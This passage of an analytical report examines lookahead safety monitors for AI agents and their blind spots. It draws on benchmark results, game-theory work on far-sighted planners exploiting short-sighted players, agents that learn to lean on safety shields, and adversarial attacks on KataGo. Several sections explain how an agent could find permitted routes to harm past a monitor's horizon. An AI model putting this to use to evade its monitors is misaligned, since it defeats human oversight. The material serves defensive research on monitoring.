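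Xiong and colleagues measured how much the forecast contributes on three of the benchmarks. VANGUARD let through 7.2%, compared with 12.3% without a written summary and 25.4% for a version that learned forecasting and judging separately. When the researchers supplied a summary of what really happened next, the rate fell only to 5.2%, so most of the remaining failures persisted even with perfect foresight. Some may occur because the monitor blocks only runs it labels unsafe and lets potentially unsafe ones continue.

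VANGUARD also did much worse when it had to forecast from only the first quarter of each run, letting through 28.0%. On LPS-Bench, which tests for delayed harm from poor planning, the rate rose from 7.5% to 49.8%.

SeerGuard forecasts a single step. It describes the phone's next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. Its world model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Predicting screens is not the same skill as recognising danger, however. Yu and colleagues compared a general model with a version that had extra training on how screens change. The extra training raised its score on next-screen questions from 70.2% to 71.4%, but the share of risky runs it recognised fell from 63.7% to 51.0%. SeerGuard's own model, which also trained on examples of risk, recognised 79.4%. (In this second test, the models judged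 complete recordings.)

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, forecasts without a language model. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. These counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability is too low.

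This forecast can cover an unlimited future, so harm cannot fall outside the period it covers. But it can still be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something important, or if the agent stops behaving as it did in the recorded runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task, but for their household tasks, a formal guarantee on the chain's accuracy would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

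A monitor's effect depends heavily on its threshold and on whether it stops the agent or only warns it. With no monitor, the household agent had unsafe outcomes in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, but also cut completion to 10.4%. Warning the agent instead cut unsafe outcomes to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. In driving tests, a threshold of 30% caused false alarms on none of the safe runs, 50% on three-quarters of them, and 70% on all of them.

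Some designs combine forecasts with other defences. DreamGuard also counts risk from earlier steps, and SafeMCP restricts which tools the agent can use.

### How an accurate predictor can miss most risks

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which are risky. A predictor flags 20 actions, 10 of them risky. It classifies those 10 and 940 harmless actions correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. But it misses the other 40 risky actions, so its recall, the share of risky actions it flags, is 20%.

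The table compares this predictor with three others. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct.

| Predictor | Risky actions flagged (of 50) | Harmless actions flagged (of 950) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 10 | 10 | 95.0% | 20% | 50% |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% | – |
| Better at spotting risk | 30 | 20 | 96.0% | 60% | 60% |
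| Very cautious | 45 | 100 | 89.5% | 90% | 31% |

When risky actions are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how a predictor classifies the harmless ones, so recall can fall from 60% to 20% while accuracy drops by one point. A predictor that never warns is as accurate as the one in the example. The cautious predictor has the lowest accuracy but catches by far the most risks.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this problem in recorded runs from two benchmarks. HarnessAudit covers digital office work with rules about access to tools and information, and IS-Bench covers simulated household tasks. They tested seven language models as predictors, five on each benchmark. Each predictor saw a run up to some point, together with the next proposed action, and had to say whether that action or a particular later one would be risky. The later actions went up to the sixth in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench.

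In several models, but not all, recall dropped after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly steady. On HarnessAudit, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall for every later action than for the first, whichever rules and forecasting method it used, although the decline was uneven. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept its recall comparatively stable when it judged the later action directly. On IS-Bench, recall sometimes recovered at the third action. Giving the predictor the full rules for the task could improve recall. High accuracy with poor recall was particularly common when the predictor had only general safety advice or rules from other tasks.

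Zhao and colleagues also compared direct forecasts with rollouts, which work through the intermediate steps. When Qwen3.5-27B forecast the sixth action with the full rules, rollouts were more accurate but direct forecasts had higher recall. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' decision to avoid rollouts, but the better method varied with the model, the measure and how far ahead the forecast was.

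A predictor can model the environment well and still have poor recall several steps ahead, because it also has to predict what the agent will do. Even a perfect simulator of the office software would not show which action the agent will take fourth. A monitor that checks every action will check the fourth one again just before it happens, when recall is usually better. Weak long-range recall is most harmful when the earlier actions have already led to a dead end, because the later warning then comes too late.

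### What happens when agents use the forecasts

Predicting an agent's failures accurately does not guarantee that intervening will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a language model that predicts when an agent will fail. It ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. When it intervened in live runs, one agent model's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed.

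Zhao and colleagues compared three setups. In the first, the agent had no safety forecasts. In the second, it could consult a predictor but was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a gate blocked actions whose predicted risk was too high, as SafePred does. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and predictor. Each cell in the table gives the results in the order none / optional / enforced.

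| Agent model | HarnessAudit: safety score | HarnessAudit: completion score | IS-Bench: completed safely (%) | IS-Bench: completed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
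| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

In the office tasks, the enforced gate made all four agents safer, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. The other three completed fewer tasks safely, with declines ranging from slight to clear. Optional forecasts did not consistently help in either setting.

Some of these differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower with the optional predictor available than without it, but the model never consulted the predictor, so forecasts can't have caused the drop. On HarnessAudit, Qwen's safety score without forecasts was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate sets of results. Gemini's 2.7-point gain there is not much larger than that 2-point spread, but Qwen's gain of 8.3 points and GLM's of 10.1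 are much larger.

With Qwen as the agent, enforced forecasts from two other models raised the safety score less than Qwen's own forecasts did. Forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash raised it by 2.7 points and forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 3.7. Task completion fell slightly in both cases.

When forecasts were optional, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of the office runs and in at most 16% of the household runs. In the office tasks, agents changed their proposed action after about nine in ten consultations, but Zhao and colleagues recorded unsafe-to-safe correction rates of only 0% to 20%.

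The enforced gate greatly increased token use. In the office tasks, average use per task rose from about 135,000 tokens with no forecasts to 288,000 with optional ones and 850,000 with the gate, 6.3 times the figure without forecasts. In the household tasks, the gate roughly tripled token use, from about 45,000 to 141,000. Each blocked action requires a new proposal and another forecast, and the models have to reread the history and rules each time.

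### Corrupted forecasts and verified steps

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts matters by altering them in the HarnessAudit tests. In four versions, they kept the verdict on whether an action was risky but removed the explanation, damaged it, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. Unrelated text raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but cut its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's safety score also rose and its completion score fell, while both of Gemini's scores fell.

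Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety scores can improve without agents properly using the forecasts. The tests support this for the explanations, but they do not show that the predictions themselves were useless, because the gate could still act on the original verdicts.

In a fifth version, the researchers reversed the verdicts, so the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Safety scores still rose, to 90.1 for Qwen, 87.4 for GLM and 100 for Gemini, but completion scores fell to 13.7, 19.8 and 4.7. This is probably because most proposals were harmless, so the gate blocked most of them and the agents did little that could break a rule. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting unless the agent also gets its work done.

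When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with local verification in an isolated copy of the environment, Qwen's safety score barely changed and GLM's slipped from 74.5 to 73.8. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion improved slightly. Inaccurate forecasts therefore seem to have been a large part of Gemini's problem, but not of Qwen's or GLM's.

All three agents still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to later decisions that did not preserve the safety of earlier ones. Gaps in the checks may also have contributed, because the gate examined only certain kinds of action and the copy could test only for violations its safety checks covered.

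In one household run, a gate reversed its own correct decision. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's feedback was to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's risk estimate was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

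In an office run, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report. The predictor found no personal data in the report and no violations, so the agent filed it. But the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

### Agents that do not look for the predictor's errors

None of these studies tests an agent that looks for the predictor's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues measure recall on recorded runs, and Wang and colleagues build their forecasts from the agent's past behaviour. Xiong and colleagues use some benchmarks with attackers who adapt over several turns, but these attackers try to manipulate the agent. The agent itself does not choose its actions based on what the monitor will miss.

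Like *DreamGuard*'s success rate, recall on ordinary runs therefore does not show whether the missed cases share a feature that an agent could recognise. Some evidence suggests that misses follow patterns. Chen and colleagues report that a main cause of SafePred's failures is that the world model misclassifies planted instructions as ordinary warnings. They link this to safety rules that do not define harm clearly enough. A test of deliberate evasion would have to measure recall after the agent has had a chance to learn such patterns.

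## What a far-sighted player gains against a short-sighted one

An agent looking for its monitor's mistakes would have to plan further ahead than the monitor forecasts. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) study this kind of contest between a planner who considers the whole game and a short-sighted player who looks only a few moves ahead. They ask how much the planner can gain and how hard it is to compute the planner's best strategy.

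The short-sighted player looks k moves ahead. The game is usually not over by then, so this player scores the positions at that depth with an evaluation function, h. In chess, h might add up the values of the remaining pieces. Some games also hide information. A poker player cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the opponent's cards, and a group of such positions is an information set, I.

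For each available action a, the short-sighted player computes

V(a) = max over plans [ Σₛ P(s | I) × Σₜ P(t | s, a, plan) × h(t) ]

Here s is a position the player might be in now, and P(s | I) is its probability given how the planner plays. A position k moves later is t, and a plan covers the player's own moves between a and t. V(a) is therefore the best average score the player expects to reach after action a. The player chooses an action with the highest V(a), using some rule to break ties. On the next turn the player looks k moves ahead again, sees a little further into the game, and may drop the earlier plan.

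A lookahead monitor resembles this player, with its horizon H in place of k and its risk score in place of h. Events after the last forecast step affect its verdict only through that score. The agent resembles the planner if it has goals beyond the horizon, which some training methods try to prevent.

A monitor differs from the short-sighted player in an important way, because it vetoes actions but doesn't choose them. The short-sighted player always takes the move with the highest score, which limits where the planner can steer the game. A monitor allows every action on the right side of its threshold, and the agent picks among them. This is as if the short-sighted player scored all those moves equally and let the planner break the tie. A monitor can also block every proposal and halt the run, which no player can do.

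Kroer and Sandholm's game also differs from monitoring in what each side knows. Their short-sighted player knows the planner's strategy and is ignorant only of what lies beyond k moves, whereas a monitor has to predict the agent's behaviour. They also assume that the planner knows h exactly, and call this a potential weakness of their approach because a planner with a wrong estimate of h can lose to the player it meant to exploit. An agent that misjudges its monitor usually has an action blocked, which does it little harm unless someone investigates the block.

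### When the best strategy is easy to compute

Suppose a chess beginner always captures the most valuable piece on offer. An opponent who knows this can predict the beginner's reply to every position. Planning against the beginner is like planning a route, because the beginner's replies don't depend on what the opponent intends to do later.

That is the easy case in Kroer and Sandholm's analysis. The table shows how hard it is to compute the planner's best strategy when the planner commits to it first and the short-sighted player responds. "Easy" means computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of positions in the game. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

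| Moves of lookahead | Information hidden from the short-sighted player | How the short-sighted player breaks ties | Computing the planner's best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | By a fixed rule | Easy |
| 1 | None | Against the planner | Easy |
| 1 | None | In the planner's favour | Hard |
| 2 or more | None | Any | Hard |
| 1 | Six or more positions look alike | Any | Hard |

With two moves of lookahead, the short-sighted player's choice depends on what the planner will do next, so the planner can influence that choice by committing to a later move. But the planner may be unable to tell apart the positions where that move comes up, so one commitment affects the short-sighted player's choices in many parts of the game. Kroer and Sandholm use this to build games in which finding the best strategy would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard puzzle about setting variables to true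 or false so that every condition in a list holds.

The problem is harder when ties go in the planner's favour than when they go against it. When they go against it, the game reduces to a two-player zero-sum game, and efficient methods for solving those have existed for decades. When they go in its favour, the two sides have to coordinate, and no efficient method can guarantee more than seven-eighths of the best possible result unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

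### Why hardness is weak protection

The results don't rule out an agent working out how to exploit a monitor that looks two or more steps ahead. NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every game of a given type (again unless P = NP), but a particular game could still be easy. Kroer and Sandholm solved games from the hard class by writing each one as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and giving it to a standard solver. A poker game with 55 positions took less than 0.2 seconds. Most versions of a game with 199 positions took less than 2 seconds, and a few with two moves of lookahead took about 10. The method could not solve Leduc poker, which has 1,935 positions, within two hours.

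Those times are for finding the best possible strategy, but an agent needs only one that works. Even the seven-eighths limit does not rule out an efficient method that always achieves seven-eighths of the maximum, so the limit would offer little protection if the outcome were a serious harm.

An agent facing a fixed monitor may also have an easier problem than the planner. The hardness proof for favourable ties depends on positions that the planner cannot distinguish. If an agent can see the current state and the monitor's verdict depends only on that state and the proposed action, the permitted actions form a map. Checking whether any permitted route leads to harm takes time proportional to the size of the map. In practice the map may be extremely large and the agent may not know which actions the monitor permits, but these obstacles shrink as agents get better at planning and learn more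 about their monitors. If the system is small enough to model, the defender can run the same search before deployment to find any permitted route to harm.

### Short-sighted players at poker

Kroer and Sandholm measured the planner's gains in the two smaller games. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack, and there is one round of betting. KJ, the larger of the two, uses two kings and two jacks and adds a shared card and a second round of betting. Ties always went against the planner, so the measured gains are conservative.

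The short-sighted player also had an unusually good evaluation function, h. It was the exact average result from each position if both players followed a particular Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Even so, when the planner moved first in Kuhn poker, the second player did worse than under optimal play if it looked one move ahead, but no worse if it looked two moves ahead.

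The difference follows from the rules of the game. If the second player raises, the planner, who moves first, still has to fold or call. A second player who looks one move ahead scores the position after the raise as though the planner will fold and call at the equilibrium rates, but the planner can do something else. Looking two moves ahead includes the planner's reply and reaches the end of the hand from every decision the second player faces. Success at that depth therefore shows that seeing to the end of the game is enough, which doesn't help a monitor whose forecast stops earlier. Kroer and Sandholm also prove that exact equilibrium values do not protect a short-sighted player in general.

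They then added random errors to h, averaging over at least 1,000 runs per setting. When every position's score had an independent error, including scores for finished hands, the planner's gains in Kuhn poker rose steadily with the size of the errors at both lookahead depths. In KJ, looking one move ahead was much worse than looking two moves ahead while the errors were small, but both became about equally bad as the errors grew. In a second version, finished hands had exact scores and errors accumulated backwards from there. Looking two moves ahead then had its clearest advantage in KJ, when the planner moved second. Looking further helps most if it replaces unreliable scores with reliable ones. Go programs can still have blind spots, even though they search much deeper than two moves.

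### Several continuations at the end of the forecast

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a single score at the end of a forecast can mislead. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and looks one move ahead. In equilibrium the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so every choice has an expected value of zero. The search therefore scores choosing rock every time as highly as any other strategy, but that score is correct only until the opponent notices and starts playing paper, which wins every round.

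Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) use a variant of this game to introduce a remedy in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game, which in this example could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Choosing rock every time now looks bad because the opponent can pick "always paper", so the searching player has to mix all three options. Brown and colleagues prove that if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from, any solution of the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full one. Kroer and Sandholm report that a very small number of strategies works well in practice, and that the method was the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at poker with more than two players.

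*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that in games with hidden information, a position's value depends on the strategies players used before reaching it. For example, a poker position is worth more or less depending on which hands the players would have played to that point.

A monitor could use the same idea by testing the last state of its forecast against several ways the agent might continue, including harmful ones. This would be a compromise between requiring at least one continuation to be safe, which assumes the agent will choose a safe one, and requiring all of them to be safe, which means searching every possible future. Testing five continuations of 300 steps each takes 1,500 simulated steps, whereas the number of possible 300-step paths with 18 actions per step has more than 370 digits.

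Because the monitor can still veto later steps, it should simulate each continuation with its own future checks in place. After the agent moves a confidential file into a workspace folder, it might share the folder publicly, but if the monitor would reliably block the sharing, it doesn't need to block the move. In the Atari bowling game, however, no later veto can change where a badly thrown ball goes. Long continuations would reveal the miss, so the monitor would block the throw.

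The guarantee for games does not carry over to open-ended tasks, because nobody can list enough continuations for an agent that can write and run its own programs. VANGUARD, the guardrail that generates eight summaries of what an agent might do next, is trained in a way that is close to the poker method. But its summaries describe what the agent is likely to do, while the poker method is strong because it lets the opponent choose the continuation that is worst for the player.

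### Agents that learn to lean on a shield

An agent can come to depend on a monitor's protection without planning to get round it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested this with a two-player video game, Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield forecasts collisions and blocks moves that are too risky. The researchers trained agents with and without the shield for 270,000 steps, then had each agent play 1,000 games with it and 1,000 without it. The table shows the wins for an agent whose rewards encouraged risky play.

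| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well, and none lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without it was clearly the best.

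An unprotected agent that crashes loses reward and learns to avoid the move that caused the crash. A shield blocks the dangerous move, so the agent never experiences the bad result. Its estimate of the move doesn't change, and the move may look like a good alternative. The researchers tried to correct this by subtracting 100 points for every blocked move, which helped but did not close the gap. They suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because the shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash some steps later, while an unprotected agent is punished for the crash itself.

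All three shielded agents also learned to win by cutting off the other snake instead of avoiding it and collecting apples. The shield presumably made this dangerous tactic more attractive by removing most of the danger.

The problem takes a slightly different form when actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, and the filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the filter limits a car to 10 metres a second, proposals of 10, 12 and 40 all result in 10 and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that 40 is penalised more than 12.

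### How much safety disappears with the filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their filter limits the robot's speed towards the nearest obstacle to α × d, where d is the remaining distance and α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres a second from 2 metres away, but only at half a metre a second from half a metre away. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

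A policy trained with only the filter reached its goal in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy that never had a filter succeeded in 51.4%, so training with the filter left the robot worse at avoiding obstacles on its own. When the researchers also rewarded the policy for proposing safe actions, it succeeded in 92.7% of layouts without the filter. A policy trained with the reward alone succeeded in 91.9%, which suggests that most of what the policy learned about safety came from the reward. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training.

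In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a larger drop in teams of robots that cross an arena. They identify two causes. A standard learning method overvalues unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter has corrected. The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the robots never practise getting out of them.

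Their experiments separate these causes. One change was to use a method that learns only from the actions the robots carried out. Another was to generate near-collision situations, record the filter's response to each, and train the policy to copy those responses. The table shows the percentage of test runs with a collision after the researchers removed the filter. All the policies were trained in teams of three.

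| Learns only from executed actions | Copies the filter in invented near-collisions | Three robots | Sixteen robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 98.3% | 100% |
| Yes | No | 8.0% | 100% |
| No | Yes | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.0% | 7.0% |

Learning only from executed actions prevented most collisions in familiar conditions, so overvalued proposals seem to have been the main problem there. It made no difference by itself in the crowded arena, where the robots repeatedly encountered situations that the filter had kept out of their training. Copying the filter's outputs in such situations helped in both settings, and adding the first change cut collisions among sixteen robots from 13% to 7%.

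Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a robot can cross the safety boundary if it can change speed instantly. If its policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, the robot crosses the boundary by at most ν/α, however long it runs. With α at 1 per second, an excess of 0.1 metres a second puts the robot at most 10 centimetres into its safety margin. Their bound on the probability of a collision also requires that the robots not meet any kind of situation much more often than the training examples covered it. The robots in the table have momentum, so these proofs don't apply to them and the evidence for their safety comes from the tests.

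Rewarding safe proposals worked well for a single robot but was less reliable for teams. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the *CBF-RL* method to three robots with momentum, 23% to 67% of runs without the filter ended in a collision.

### If the filter stays on

Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is a defect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* keeps the filter on after training and proves optimality for the policy and filter together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical to its method, because the policy learns to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. These positions are compatible, because an agent can safely rely on a filter that is always present and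 never wrong. The Snake results are consistent with this, since no agent collided while the shield was on.

A monitor gives no protection in its blind spot, so the agent's behavior there depends on what it learned in training. If the blind spot existed during training, the agent has had a chance to learn to avoid the harm there, but it has no reason to do so unless the harm reduced its reward. The blind spot may also be new, perhaps because the world model makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations or because someone has shortened the forecast to save time. The agent is then in the same position as the snake without its shield, and it may propose actions that the monitor used to stop.

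These experiments all removed the filter entirely instead of testing one that fails only in some states, so the drop from 98.8% to 38.7% does not predict how large a drop a small gap would cause. They also involved games and robots. For current AI models, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch them are weakening.

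Developers can measure how much an agent depends on its monitor by switching the monitor off in a simulator or an isolated copy of the environment. The Snake researchers did this every 10,000 training steps, running 1,000 games without the shield each time. This test shows which dangerous actions the agent would take if nothing stopped it, and therefore which monitor failures would matter most.

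## Evidence from Go that deeper search can leave a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and the only harm is losing, so a program that looks ahead needs neither a learned simulator nor a list of unsafe states. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, lets users set how much it searches before each move. If it keeps making the same mistake however much it searches, the fault must lie in how it judges positions and picks lines of play to explore.

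David Wu, KataGo's creator, describes how it works in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview by Go Magic. A neural network takes a board position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the suggested moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and continues from the promising ones. Search size is measured in visits, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) defines as the number of moves evaluated. The search uses the network's estimate instead of playing to the end of the game, as the short-sighted player in Kroer and Sandholm's games uses an evaluation function.

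Most of KataGo's strength comes from those estimates. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who thought that Shin read ahead better than the program in all three games, and that KataGo's real advantage over people was in estimating who is winning.

### An adversary that beat ten million visits

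Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. As the adversary began to win, it moved from early versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and then to larger search budgets.

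The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers then added a rule that forbade early passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed. But when they trained a new adversary the same way against KataGo with the rule in place, it learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

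This second adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo already plays well above the best human level. It won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary used 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. Unlike the planner in Kroer and Sandholm's games, it was therefore not looking further ahead than its opponent, KataGo. It had learned during training which positions KataGo misjudges. It otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

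In games it went on to lose, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. A monitor with this fault would have shown high confidence in its wrong verdicts until then, so a rule that blocks actions when confidence is low would have taken effect too late.

Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

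### Three defences and their new adversaries

KataGo learns by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of those games from positions in which the circular attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the networks trained this way, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

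Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds to expose the defender to new attacks. Each defender learned to beat the adversary from the round before. The more important test was whether it could also beat an adversary trained afterwards.

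The table shows how often adversaries won at two search budgets. Training cost is the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Training cost | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, undefended | Original circular attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, trained on circular positions | Retrained circular attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
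| May 2024, trained on more of them | Retrained circular attack | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The May 2024 version had trained on examples from the attacks that beat its predecessor, but still lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. The nine rounds of training also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

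The third defence was a new network design. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. In Go, a group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, the empty points next to its stones. A comment on the essay *Go has been un-solved* suggests that a convolutional network learns a shortcut for counting liberties that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on loops. For instance, if the network passes counts from each stone to its neighbours, it could count the same liberties again when the stones form a ring.

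Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may rarely build rings and so has little chance to learn about them.

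Nearly all the reliable attacks used circular groups of stones that differed in size, position and contents, which hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside it first. The defended networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

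The exception was an attack on the December 2023 network that got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo could not recapture a stone because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the adversary used this to revive a group that had seemed lost. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did much worse against larger searches.

### Why more search helped without curing the fault

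A search of this kind values a move roughly by averaging the network's estimates for the positions it explores after that move. Suppose the network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 99%, although the opponent can force the capture of a ring. The search explores 1,000 positions, and in ten of them the capture is close enough for the network to rate the game as lost. The average is still 98%. With more visits, the search explores the opponent's winning line more heavily and the average falls. But if the network wrongly rates all 1,000 positions at 99%, the average stays at 99%, and exploring another 1,000 positions that it misjudges in the same way doesn't lower it.

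Search therefore corrects an error only if it reaches positions where the error disappears. Depth grows much more slowly than the number of visits, because the number of continuations multiplies with every move. If a search considered the same number of replies at each turn, going from 4,096 visits to ten million would take about 2,400 times the work but not quite double the depth. KataGo saves effort by exploring some lines much more deeply than others, but it chooses those lines with guidance from the same network that misjudges the ring, so the search may neglect the moves that would reveal the mistake.

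How much search helps depends on the error. Against the separately trained adversary in the last row of the table, eight times as many visits cut the loss rate from 81% to 4%. For the May 2024 network, sixteen times as many visits cut the loss rate only from 75% to 56%. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that a moderate increase in search solves the problem.

KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that applies corrections from later positions to earlier ones. If a user steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, the program is far more likely to find that move when the user returns to an earlier position, but the user still has to lead it to the right position first.

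The same applies to a monitor for language-model agents. If its world model does not classify a public sharing link as a leak, a longer forecast helps only when the extra steps reach an event it does classify as a leak, such as a stranger downloading the file.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to add examples to the training data. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the network now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, liberties, the spaces they enclose and the groups they are fighting, and these features combine in far more ways than anyone can include in the data. A large enough ring with an unusual combination can still fool the network. People, by contrast, often understand the idea after a few examples.

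The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's site says that training on blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. Neural networks for Go, it says, are still relatively weak when very large groups are involved or when two groups race to capture each other. Morse told Lantz that the developers' online community still welcomes positions that KataGo gets wrong, to use in training.

Newer network designs look promising, but their published results do not settle whether they remove the blind spot. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with KataGo-style convolutional ones and cut an existing adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%, but that adversary had not trained against the new design. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old adversaries and then lost to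 new ones.

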